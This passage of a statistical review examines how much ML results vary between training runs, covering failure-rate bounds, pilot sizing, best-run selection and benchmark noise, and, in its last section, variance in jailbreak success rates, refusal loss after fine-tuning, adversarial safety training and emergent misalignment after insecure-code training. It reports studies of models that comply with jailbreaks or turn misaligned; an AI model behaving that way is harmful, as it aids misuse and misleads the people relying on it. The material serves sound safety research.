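Choi and colleagues propose publishing this bound in a "recipe card", alongside the bar, the tolerance, the number of runs and every run's score. They tested the idea on hallucination detectors, which judge whether an answer to a question is made up. They fine-tuned nine language models, from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to Qwen3-14B, on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples. This gave 36 recipes, and they ran each one 59 times, for 2,124 runs. A run failed if its balanced accuracy on 500 fixed test examples was below 0.70,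 where guessing gives 0.50.

They then compared six rules for approving a recipe, with a tolerance of 10%. For the last column, they repeatedly split each recipe's runs at random, used 29 to decide whether to approve the recipe, and checked how often the other 30 failed.

| Approve if | Approved from 5 runs | Approved from 59 runs | Approved from 59 runs although over 10% failed | Approvals where over 10% of the other runs failed |
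|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.0% |
| Median is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.3% |
| 10th percentile of bootstrap means is at least 0.70 | 25 | 27 | 15 | 45.7% |
| Mean minus two standard deviations is at least 0.70 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 4.3% |
| At most 10% of runs fail | 19 | 12 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Upper bound on failure rate is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.6% |

Of the 27 recipes with a good enough mean, 15 failed in more than 10% of runs. Using a bootstrap interval instead of the mean hardly helped, because the interval also estimates the average. One of the 15 was the detector mentioned earlier that failed in about one run in five, a RoBERTa-large model trained on 2,000 examples. Its mean was 0.884, and it failed in 12 of 59 runs, which gives an upper bound of 28.6% on its failure rate.

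Subtracting two standard deviations worked well with 29 runs, but it approved more recipes when applied to five runs than to 59. Small samples often contain no failed run, which makes the standard deviation look small. Counting failures without a bound has a similar problem, since a recipe with no failures in five runs appears to have a failure rate of zero. The binomial bound avoids both errors, but it is strict and did not approve three recipes that failed in only 3 to 5 of 59 runs.

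The failure rate of 15 out of 27 may not be typical of fine-tuning. Each run used its own sample of training examples from a larger pool, so the failures don't come only from initial weights and data order. The settings also weren't chosen for stability. In a separate comparison, Mistral-7B failed in 21% of runs under one recipe and 2% under another that trained longer with a lower learning rate and differed in several other settings. The argument against judging a recipe by its average doesn't depend on these rates.

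A bound also applies only to the recipe tested, including its data. BERT-base with 500 examples had no failures in 59 runs. When Choi and colleagues adapted its training to detect hallucinations in dialogue, 20 of 29 runs failed.

### Why pilot runs mislead

The formulas for differences and equivalence need σ, which researchers usually estimate from a few pilot runs. Knopov and Shvai based their figure of 12 runs on four runs in total. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true variance means that the number of runs needed per method could range from 4 to about 430.

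They tested a larger pilot using their 1,000 image classifiers. They drew five runs for each of two groups, estimated σ, calculated how many runs would give 80% power, and then drew that many new runs. Both groups came from the same recipe, so they were equivalent, but the test certified equivalence only 60% of the time with a margin of one point and 66% with a margin of 1.73 points.

An estimated variance falls below the true value more often than above it, so most pilots lead to a study with too few runs. Pilots also often miss rare bad runs, which contribute a lot of the variance. A ten-run pilot has about a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of runs.

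A cautious estimate of the variance largely fixes this. Knopov and Shvai replaced the pilot estimate with its upper 80% confidence bound, which is about 1.74 times as large for ten pilot runs in two groups. This raised the success rates to 78% and 80%. The average total, including the pilot, rose from 77 to 121 runs for the tighter margin and from 34 to 50 for the wider one.

The difference observed in a pilot is an even worse basis for planning. With five runs per recipe, its standard error is 0.63σ, so it can easily be twice the true difference or have the wrong sign. Researchers are also more likely to continue after a pilot that happens to show a large difference. Krishnamachari instead recommends planning for the smallest difference that would matter.

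### Choosing the best run

Developers often train several models and keep the best. If run scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs averages 0.85σ above the recipe's mean, the best of ten averages 1.54σ above it, and the best of 100 averages 2.51σ above it. Comparing the best of ten runs of recipe A with the best of three runs of recipe B therefore gives A an average advantage of about 0.7σ, even if the recipes are identical.

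Part of the best run's lead also comes from luck on the prompts used to choose it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each type of probe from 100 seeds, chose the seed with the lowest error on validation data and tested it on different data. The chosen seed's weighted test error was lower than the median seed's by an average of 0.8 percentage points across probe types, and by 0.3 points for the median type. Changing the type of probe mattered far more, as the error was 6.4% for a simple linear probe and 2.5% for the best type. Some seeds would have done much better on the test data than the chosen ones, but the validation data didn't identify them.

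The seeds here change only the probe, since Gemini stays fixed. Choosing one probe for deployment is reasonable if the developer tests it on data that wasn't used to choose it. Kramár and colleagues also compared probe types by estimating how often the best of 100 seeds of one type would beat the best of 100 of another. This comparison is between whole procedures, including the selection of the best seed, so one independent repetition is a set of 100 seeds. They approximated such repetitions by resampling the seeds they had, which can't produce a seed better than the best one observed.

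Choosing the best of several runs can also make a recipe safer to use without making it more reliable. If one run in five fails and the test always detects failures, a company that trains three models and releases the best one will release a failure only 0.8% of the time, when all three fail. Someone who retrains the model once still has a one-in-five chance of getting a failure.

Dropping crashed runs without reporting it has the same effect as selecting good runs. Krishnamachari advises writing down beforehand the rules for excluding runs and reporting how many were excluded, because the crash rate is also a result.

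### Adding runs after seeing the results

A researcher who gets an unclear result may train a few more runs and test again. Each test is another chance of a false positive. If the recipes don't differ, testing at the 5% level after each of two equal batches gives a false positive about 8% of the time. The rate rises to 14% with five batches and 19% with ten.

Failure-rate claims have the same problem. A recipe that fails in 10% of runs has a 9.8% chance of producing 22 runs without a failure. Someone who discards every set of 22 that contains a failure and starts again has a 65% chance of getting a failure-free set within ten attempts.

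The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance. Before training anything, Reveron-Fonseca wrote a plan that listed three pilot seeds and a rule for generating 27 more. The pilot runs could safely count towards the final 30 because their results didn't affect the total. When a pilot determines the number of runs, Knopov and Shvai recommend leaving its runs out of the final test.

Researchers can also plan to check the results more than once. Choi and colleagues point out that the total error level is at most the sum of the error levels of the successive verdicts, so a developer can divide the total between them beforehand. With a tolerance of 10% and a total error level of 10%, each of two verdicts could use 5%. The recipe would pass if none of the first 29 runs failed. If any failed, the developer would train 17 more and approve the recipe if at most one of all 46 had failed.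 Allowing a second check raises the minimum number of runs from 22 to 29.

*AdaStop* (2023) takes a similar approach to ranking reinforcement learning agents. It tests the agents after each group of runs and stops when it can rank them at the chosen confidence level, so clear differences need fewer runs. It handles several agents on a single task, but its guarantees for comparing averages are still incomplete with few runs.

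## Retraining experiments on accuracy and benchmark scores

The formulas for the number of runs require the standard deviation (SD) of scores between runs. For accuracy on large tests, the SD is usually below one percentage point, so a few runs per recipe can detect a difference of one or two points. For some recipes, the SD exceeds ten points, usually because some runs fail outright.

### Early evidence

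Deep reinforcement learning researchers were among the first to warn that comparisons based on a few seeds were unreliable (Henderson et al., 2018; Agarwal et al., 2021). *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, shows that the problem persists. By its measure, the average confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs happened to agree.

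Fine-tuning BERT was similarly erratic. In 2020 Dodge and colleagues got much better results by rerunning it many times and keeping the best run, while Mosbach and colleagues recommended lower learning rates to avoid failed runs.

Bouthillier and colleagues found in 2021 that randomness in data order affected results more than randomness in initial weights, but some studies found the reverse. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) showed with image classifiers that these effects don't simply add up. After 64 passes through the data, varying only the initial weights gave an SD of 0.158 points, and varying the weights, data order and image edits together gave 0.160. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found much the same for language models with 300 million parameters. The SD of their loss (prediction error) was 0.0076 when only the initial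 weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. A study that varies only one source of randomness may therefore capture most of the variation, provided training is long enough.

Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 25 pretrained MultiBERTs five times per task and averaged the scores. The original BERT scored within the range of these 25 copies on most tasks, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on SQuAD, a reading test. This is weak evidence that the original recipe was different, since any one of 26 equivalent models would come first or last on about one test in 13.

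### Lucky runs and test-set noise

In a paper first released as *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan argues that most of the variation between ordinary training runs is harmless. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

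The reason is that runs make nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these events were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. With n test images and independent errors, the variance of the scores would be

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This predicts an SD of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. The small difference between the two variances estimates the between-run variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on unlimited images of the same kind. The corresponding SD is only 0.033 points. Jordan found a similar SD, 0.034 points, for 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

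Noise of this kind is hard to avoid because it follows from a property called calibration. Among images that 30% of runs label as cats, for example, about 30% really are cats. For a task with two classes, Jordan proves that calibration makes the variance of test scores about (error rate)/(2n), plus any true variance between runs. At a 10% error rate on 1,000 items, test scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points even if all runs were equally good.

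The relevant figure depends on the claim. For choosing a run to deploy, only differences in true accuracy matter, so keeping the best of many CIFAR-10 runs gains almost nothing. For comparing two recipes on a fixed benchmark, the full SD of 0.15 applies, because a single run of each could differ by 0.4 points through chance alone. A test set with ten times as many images would reduce that SD to about 0.06, but no test set could reduce it below 0.033.

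A researcher needs every run's result on every item to separate true between-run variance from the variance due to independent errors. Subtracting the variance predicted for independent errors from the observed variance of the scores gives an estimate of the true between-run variance. With three runs, this estimate is extremely rough and can easily be negative.

### Where runs really do differ

Jordan's conclusion holds for long, stable training tested on data like the training data. After only four passes through CIFAR-10, the SD was 0.56 points, and 0.52 of that reflected real differences in quality. Raising the learning rate above its best value increased the true variance fivefold but raised the SD on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168. The measured spread can therefore rise only slightly when the real differences between models grow a lot.

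The type of test matters too. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet classifiers on five sets of images and estimated the SD of their true accuracy on each:

| Test images | SD of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 0.034 |
| New photographs collected to match it | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| Sketches | 0.257 |

The last three sets were designed to differ from the training images. Jordan estimates that, with an SD of 0.257, a set of 50 runs will on average contain two models that differ by more than a point in accuracy on sketches but are practically equal on ordinary photographs. Across runs, accuracy on one unfamiliar set also generally did not correlate with accuracy on another, except for a weak correlation between ImageNet-R and the sketches, perhaps because both contain many drawings. Liao and Liang's language models similarly agreed on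 ordinary documents but disagreed on edited ones.

"Harmless" also refers only to average accuracy. Two CIFAR-10 models trained with different seeds give different answers on about 5% of test images, which matters to anyone who relies on the answer for a particular image.

### Pretrained language models

Two studies have repeated language-model pretraining ten times per recipe. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new training runs to the existing Pythia run at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, but individual answers were much less consistent. Agreement on answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for identical answers), reached about 0.5 early in training and stayed there.

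For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. The next table compares the SD between runs with the standard error from the finite number of test items, which is calculated from the paper's confidence intervals. Both are averages over 21 checkpoints.

| Test | Items | SD between runs (points) | Standard error from items (points) |
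|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

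In the last three rows, the SD between runs is larger than the standard error for a single model. Madaan and colleagues point out that the SD is generally well below the model's 95% interval, but that interval extends almost two standard errors each way.

Those three rows also bear on Jordan's argument, because independent errors can't produce a larger SD than the standard error from the items. They produce a smaller one when some items are harder than others. If these estimates are accurate, the models really differed in how well they handled BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU and MATH. But they scored close to chance on MMLU and solved under 2% of the MATH problems, so we may learn little about stronger models from these differences. In the first four rows, test-set noise could explain all of the spread.

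Stability also depended on the benchmark in other pretraining experiments. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found large differences in accuracy on many tests, even with the data order fixed, though accuracy on HellaSwag was relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a short first stage on artificial data helps 3-billion-parameter models. With three seeds per approach, the effect kept its sign in every category of practical tasks. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the baseline models differed from one another by 1.6 points.

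### Fine-tuning

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned two language models with ten seeds on each of 12 tasks. They updated all of RoBERTa-large's roughly 350 million parameters. For Llama 3.2 3B, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They also measured how often two runs gave the same answer.

This agreement rate makes it possible to check Jordan's account. On a yes/no task, two runs disagree on item i with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). If they disagree on a share D of all n items, independent errors would therefore give an SD of √(D/2n). The table compares this prediction with the measured SD, using the standard sizes of the test sets. (Bui and colleagues call their figures variances, but their formula takes the square root.)

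| Task (items) | RoBERTa, predicted | RoBERTa, measured | Llama, predicted | Llama, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, paraphrases (408) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| SST-2, sentiment (872) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions (3,270) | 0.4 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| COPA, cause and effect (100) | 4.2 | 16.8 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

*SD in percentage points.*

Test-set noise can explain most of the variation on the first two tasks. On BoolQ and COPA, the runs differed far more than independent errors would explain, so some models really were better than others. Llama's scores usually varied less between runs than RoBERTa's, but its individual answers were not clearly more consistent.

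Even for one model and one task, the SD can depend heavily on the setup. Both benchmark collections that Bui and colleagues used include the inference task RTE. RoBERTa's average accuracy on it was 85% with an SD of 1.5 points in one collection, and 73% with an SD of 16.7 points in the other, probably because the training settings differed. An SD from someone else's fine-tuning of the same model can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

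*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a model of about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, an SD of 4.4 points. The paper describes training variation as roughly twice as large as sampling error, which it puts at ±3.4 points for 1,000 test items. That margin corresponds to a standard error of 1.7 points, and the SD between runs is about 2.5 times as large. But three runs leave the SD very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 16. The retraining was still valuable because it showed that every effect of data or training method measured from single runs was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores, and the researchers withdrew five conclusions.

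### Reasoning tests and reinforcement learning

Scores on small reasoning tests vary between runs even when nobody retrains the model. AIME 2024, a mathematics contest often used as a benchmark, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine fixed models with 20 sampling seeds each on three mathematics benchmarks, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations, which cuts this noise to about a third.

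Averaging over more questions also reduces the variation between seeds. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B and repeated the evaluation with three seeds. Scores on one contest ranged from 20.4% to 27.1%, but the average over four contests ranged only from 34.0% to 35.3%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested models that other groups had trained from a small DeepSeek model using reinforcement learning. The improvements over the original model all fell within the range that its scores varied by chance, so a single evaluation could not have established them. This is evidence about the released models, but a claim about the training methods requires retraining.

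Several recent studies have done that, mostly with GRPO, a method that rewards an answer according to how it compares with other answers to the same question. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks had an SD of 0.4 to 0.6 points over three seeds. A modified method called VEPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points with every seed and at both model sizes. The SD of these paired gains was 0.2 to 0.3 points, so sharing seeds seems to have reduced the noise in the comparison, unlike in Knopov and Shvai's image classifiers. In *QLPO* (2026), the average score on five benchmarks had SDs of 0.4 to 0.7 points. The paper's method shortened answers by 27% and 49% in two models, but its accuracy gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points were too small to distinguish from seed noise.

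Scores on single benchmarks vary more between runs than overall scores do. *PRIOR* (2026) trained models to use tools on images. The SD of its overall accuracy was 0.2 points for one starting model and 1.1 for another, but the SD reached 3.4 on a chart-reading test. *DAGent* (2026) trained research agents with three seeds and found SDs below 1.6 points on each of three benchmarks. *SD-Search* (2026) used five seeds and found SDs of 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with over 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 on one with 125. If test-set noise explained the whole spread, the SD on the large tests should be about a fifth of the SD on the small one, or roughly 0.5 points. The measured values are somewhat larger, which suggests some real differences between runs, although the tests also differ in content.

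A gain measured with one seed can disappear when the training is repeated with others. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to rare solutions. With the seed of the main experiment, the variant raised accuracy on AIME problems from 7.6% to 8.6%. With the other two seeds it did slightly worse than GRPO, and the average gain across all three was 0.1 points. When the models had 256 attempts at each problem, the variant beat GRPO with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

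### Smooth variation and collapse

The standard deviation (SD) summarizes scores well when they vary smoothly around an average, but a few failed runs can produce the same SD. RoBERTa averaged 73% on COPA, with an SD of 17 points. These figures would be the same if half the runs scored about 90% and the other half scored about 56%, which is close to guessing.

In the Greek fine-tuning study, two runs had almost identical accuracy and the third scored nearly eight points lower. The weaker run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, versus 10% and 3% for the others, and did much worse on logic. All three runs reasoned in Greek, so some properties can be stable across runs even when accuracy varies.

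Failures also occur in pretraining. Among the 50 PolyPythias runs, van der Wal and colleagues identified two outliers, both at the largest size, with sudden jumps in the training loss and lower final accuracy. Two failures in the ten runs at that size are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%. The outliers' weights began to change in an unusual pattern long before their scores fell, but predicting a run's final accuracy from this pattern required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

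Variation between training runs can differ greatly even between two sizes of the same model. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC. BERT-base had a standard deviation (SD) of 0.80 points, but nearly all of that was test-set noise, and its true SD, which excludes this noise, was only 0.21. BERT-large had an SD of 2.24 and a true SD of 2.08. Keeping the best run, as Dodge and colleagues did, is therefore useful for BERT-large but nearly pointless for BERT-base.

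Results from reinforcement learning can be equally uneven. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) trains an image that steers a model when added to its input. On four of five tasks, the SD over three seeds was 1.7 to 3.1 points, but on the fifth, a tool-use task, accuracy ranged from 68% to 83%. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents designed the training of a 4-billion-parameter model. Most SDs over three seeds were between one and three points, and the largest was 6.9. When scores vary this unevenly, counting the runs that miss a required level is more informative than comparing averages.

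### Typical standard deviations

The SDs in the table are starting values for the formulas. They are calculated from scores on a fixed test and include the test-set noise specific to each run, so they suit comparisons on that same test.

| Setting | Runs per recipe | Typical SD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, long training, 10,000 test images | 60,000 | 0.15 |
| Pretraining a 7B language model, tests with over 1,000 items | 10 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
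| Pretraining a 7B language model, tests with 100 to 164 items | 10 | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| Stable fine-tuning, single task | 10 | 0.1 to 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning in which some runs probably fail | 10 | 7 to 17 |
| Reinforcement learning, average over several benchmarks | 3 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, single benchmark | 3 to 5 | 0.6 to 3.4, occasionally about 7 |

Verma's figure of about 5 points for reinforcement learning is near the top of this range. Most of the reinforcement-learning figures come from only three runs per recipe, so they need a wide safety margin. For planning, Knopov and Shvai used the upper 80% confidence bound on the SD, which is 2.1 times the estimated SD with three runs and 1.3 times with ten. If the SD is estimated at 0.5 points, detecting a one-point gain would take about six runs per recipe using the estimate itself. It would take about 19 if the estimate came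 from three runs and the researcher used the upper bound.

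## Retraining experiments on safety behaviour

Rates of harmful answers can vary by several percentage points between runs of the same training recipe, more than accuracy on large tests usually does. Models from two runs with similar rates may also give harmful answers to different prompts. Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study repeated both pretraining and safety training, so it can separate the variation from each stage.

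### Which jailbreaks work on a model

Chang and colleagues tested each of their 150 one-billion-parameter models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each model and prompt, they recorded the non-refusal rate, the share of the model's 20 answers that an automatic judge did not label as refusals. They correlated these rates across prompts for each pair of models. A correlation of 1 means the same prompts are relatively effective against both models.

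With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues compared each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. The agreement between the halves gives the model's reliability, ρ, the correlation expected between two separate tests of that model with 20 answers per prompt. The corrected correlation between models 1 and 2 is then

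observed correlation / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

All models received the same kind of safety training, and its seed changed only the order of the examples.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173 (95% interval 0.167 to 0.179), and a new data recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The interval comes from resampling whole recipes, which avoids treating pairs that share a run as independent.

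The figure of 0.811 makes the runs look more alike than they are, because almost any model refuses the plainest requests and complies with the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues took the 1,212 prompts that combine one of 91 jailbreak templates with one of 300 harmful requests, and subtracted the average effect of each template and each request. This widened the gap between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only a recipe from 0.210 to 0.525.

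The judge's errors explain little of this. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their labels gave a gap of 0.156 before noise correction, and the judge's labels gave 0.203 on the same answers.

The differences matter most for ranking attacks. The most effective template on one model was also the most effective on 67% of copies with a new safety-training seed, but on only 27% of models from another pretraining run. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 2.2% of copies and 25.3% of models from another pretraining run. A finding that one attack is the most effective therefore applies mostly to the model tested. Jailbreaks still transferred well on average. The top 10% of prompts on one model worked about 93% as often on another run of the same recipe.

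### How often jailbreaks work

A correlation doesn't measure the overall level. If a new recipe raised every jailbreak's success rate by five percentage points, the average would rise by five points but the correlation would stay the same. The recipe matters much more for the average than for the correlation. It accounts for 49% of the variance in the average between models (interval 12 to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16 to 59%) and the safety-training seed for 19% (11 to 37%). These intervals are wide, so the recipe may not matter more than the pretraining run.

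Estimating a recipe's average from a single model gives a standard error of 3.44 points, and the recipes' averages have an SD of 3.5 points. When the noise is as large as the real differences, single models from two recipes rank in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' observation that 23.4% of comparisons were contradictory. Detecting a difference of 3.5 points with 80% power would take about 17 pretraining runs per recipe. These points are on the judge's scale, which overstates compliance. The average non-refusal rate was 53% on that scale and 28% after a correction based on human labels.

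The variance shares also suggest where extra runs help most. Within a recipe, the pretraining run contributes 32/51 of the variance and the safety-training seed 19/51. With a total of 3.44² = 11.8 squared points, that makes about 7.4 and 4.4. For G pretraining runs with k safety-training seeds each, the variance of the average is (7.4 + 4.4/k)/G. Six models can therefore give very different precision:

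| Source of the six models | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, six safety-training seeds | 2.9 |
| Three pretraining runs, two safety-training seeds each | 1.8 |
| Six pretraining runs, one safety-training seed each | 1.4 |

However, one pretraining run took about 745 GPU-hours, while one safety-training run took about 30. For a fixed compute budget, about four safety-training runs per pretraining run therefore give the most precision, though two are nearly as good. Researchers who can download several pretrained copies, as Chang and colleagues did, should use as many different ones as possible.

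### Retraining from the same seed

Chang and colleagues tested how much the seed itself contributes by pretraining one of the models twice more from its original seed. Both reruns started from the same initial weights as the original and read the data in the same order. After safety training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, compared with 0.814 for different seeds of that recipe and 0.985 for copies of a single run. Repeating the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between different seeds and copies of a single run.

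Even that small contribution is uncertain. The three same-seed pairs of pretraining runs had correlations of 0.839, 0.842 and 0.851, and the three pairs with different seeds had 0.793, 0.815 and 0.833. But one of the reruns also had correlations of 0.827 and 0.829 with the models from the other two seeds. On harmless prompts, that rerun correlated less with the original (0.793) than models from different seeds did with each other (0.851). The published intervals were computed by resampling only prompts, and all the same-seed evidence comes from one seed of one recipe.

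Chang and colleagues used different hardware and software from the original team, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason their reruns differed from the original. Their two reruns shared a setup, yet the correlation between them was only 0.011 higher than between the first rerun and the original (interval −0.001 to 0.023). Small timing differences inside the GPUs are probably enough to make runs diverge. In a separate test of three short runs from one seed, most of the weights differed by a few millionths of their size after the first training step, and by 2% after 100 steps. In a full rerun, the distance from the original weights reached 86% of the usual distance between runs with different seeds after 2,500 of 69,369 steps, and 94% by the end.

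Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order had no detectable effect, with an estimate of −0.001 for each. Without deterministic software, a rerun from the same seed is therefore almost a new run as far as jailbreaks are concerned, so studying a particular model's weaknesses requires its saved weights.

### Harmfulness after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. In every case, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled, so the direction of the effect didn't depend on the seed.

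The size of the increase varied more. In the widest case, a Llama model after four passes through one dataset, harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. Five values from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations (SDs) on average, so this range suggests an SD of about 0.04, or 4 points. Some of that variation comes from randomness in the sampled answers, and the widest of many cases overstates the typical spread. With an SD of 4 points, detecting a five-point difference would take about 11 runs per recipe.

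A single training run could easily have shown the smaller effects in reverse. For example, Llama was more harmful on average when Fraser and colleagues sampled its answers with more randomness, but the ranges across seeds overlapped heavily. Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions made a far larger difference, causing much less harm than training on human-written answers.

### When three runs are enough

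Three runs per method can settle a comparison if the difference between methods is much larger than the variation between runs. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that train a chatbot against an attacking model, which learns at the same time. MAGIC is the older method, and DACE adds a reward for varied attacks and reuses old attacks that still work. Across three seeds per method, jailbreaks succeeded 19.8, 21.2 and 18.1% of the time against the MAGIC models, and 6.8, 6.2 and 7.6% of the time against the DACE models.

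The averages differ by 12.8 points, and the SDs are 1.6 and 0.7. Welch's t-interval for the difference is about 9.6 to 16.1 points. The SDs are uncertain, but even if the pooled SD were 3.5 points, the top of its 95% interval, the difference would be almost four SDs. However, with three runs per recipe, an exact permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10. The conclusion therefore depends on assuming that run scores don't occasionally jump by ten points or more. These six scores make that assumption plausible but can't prove it.

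The same runs also support a limited claim of equivalence. On one test of 250 harmless requests, DACE complied 94.1% of the time and MAGIC complied 94.2% of the time. The 90% interval for the difference extends about 0.8 points each way, so it fits within a one-point margin for those requests.

All these runs start from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one of the three MAGIC runs is the published original. A larger problem is that the judge also supplied the reward in DACE's training. Yu and colleagues had two independent judges rescore a single DACE run and compared the results with the scores MAGIC's developers had published from the same judges. DACE's advantage on the jailbreak prompts was 21 points with one judge and 0.5 points with the other, a disagreement that more seeds would not resolve.

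Three runs were too few to show which of two model immunization methods worked better. Model immunization aims to make a model harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared its method, BECON, with an earlier one, RepNoise. Across three seeds, the harmful scores (lower is better) were 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6 for BECON and 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 for RepNoise. RepNoise did much better than BECON with the first seed and much worse with the other two. RepNoise's average is 6.8 points higher, but the t-interval for the difference runs from about −30 to 43.

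BECON may nevertheless be more consistent, which could matter as much as the average for a defence against misuse. The SDs are about 1.7 and 15 points, and a standard test for equal SDs gives p = 0.025. That test is very sensitive to departures from a normal distribution, so more models would have to be trained to confirm the difference.

### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein note that 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned on eight questions the original team had picked for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code.

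For their 12 open models, Schreiber and Goldstein collected three completions for each of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the writer would do after a betrayal. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. A t-test then compared the 720 scores after insecure-code training with the 720 after secure-code training. Insecure-code training significantly increased misalignment with both seeds in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, with one seed in three models, and with neither in six. The remaining model had only one seed.

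These tests treat completions as the sample, so each result applies only to the particular models tested. An effect can be significant in one run and not in another without the two runs differing significantly, so the three models with mixed results don't necessarily vary a lot between runs. The published figures are enough to check whether two runs differ. Dividing each difference by the z-value that matches its p-value gives its standard error, and the standard error of the gap between two runs is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

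| Model | First seed | Second seed | p-value for the gap between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | about 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | about 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | 0.005 |

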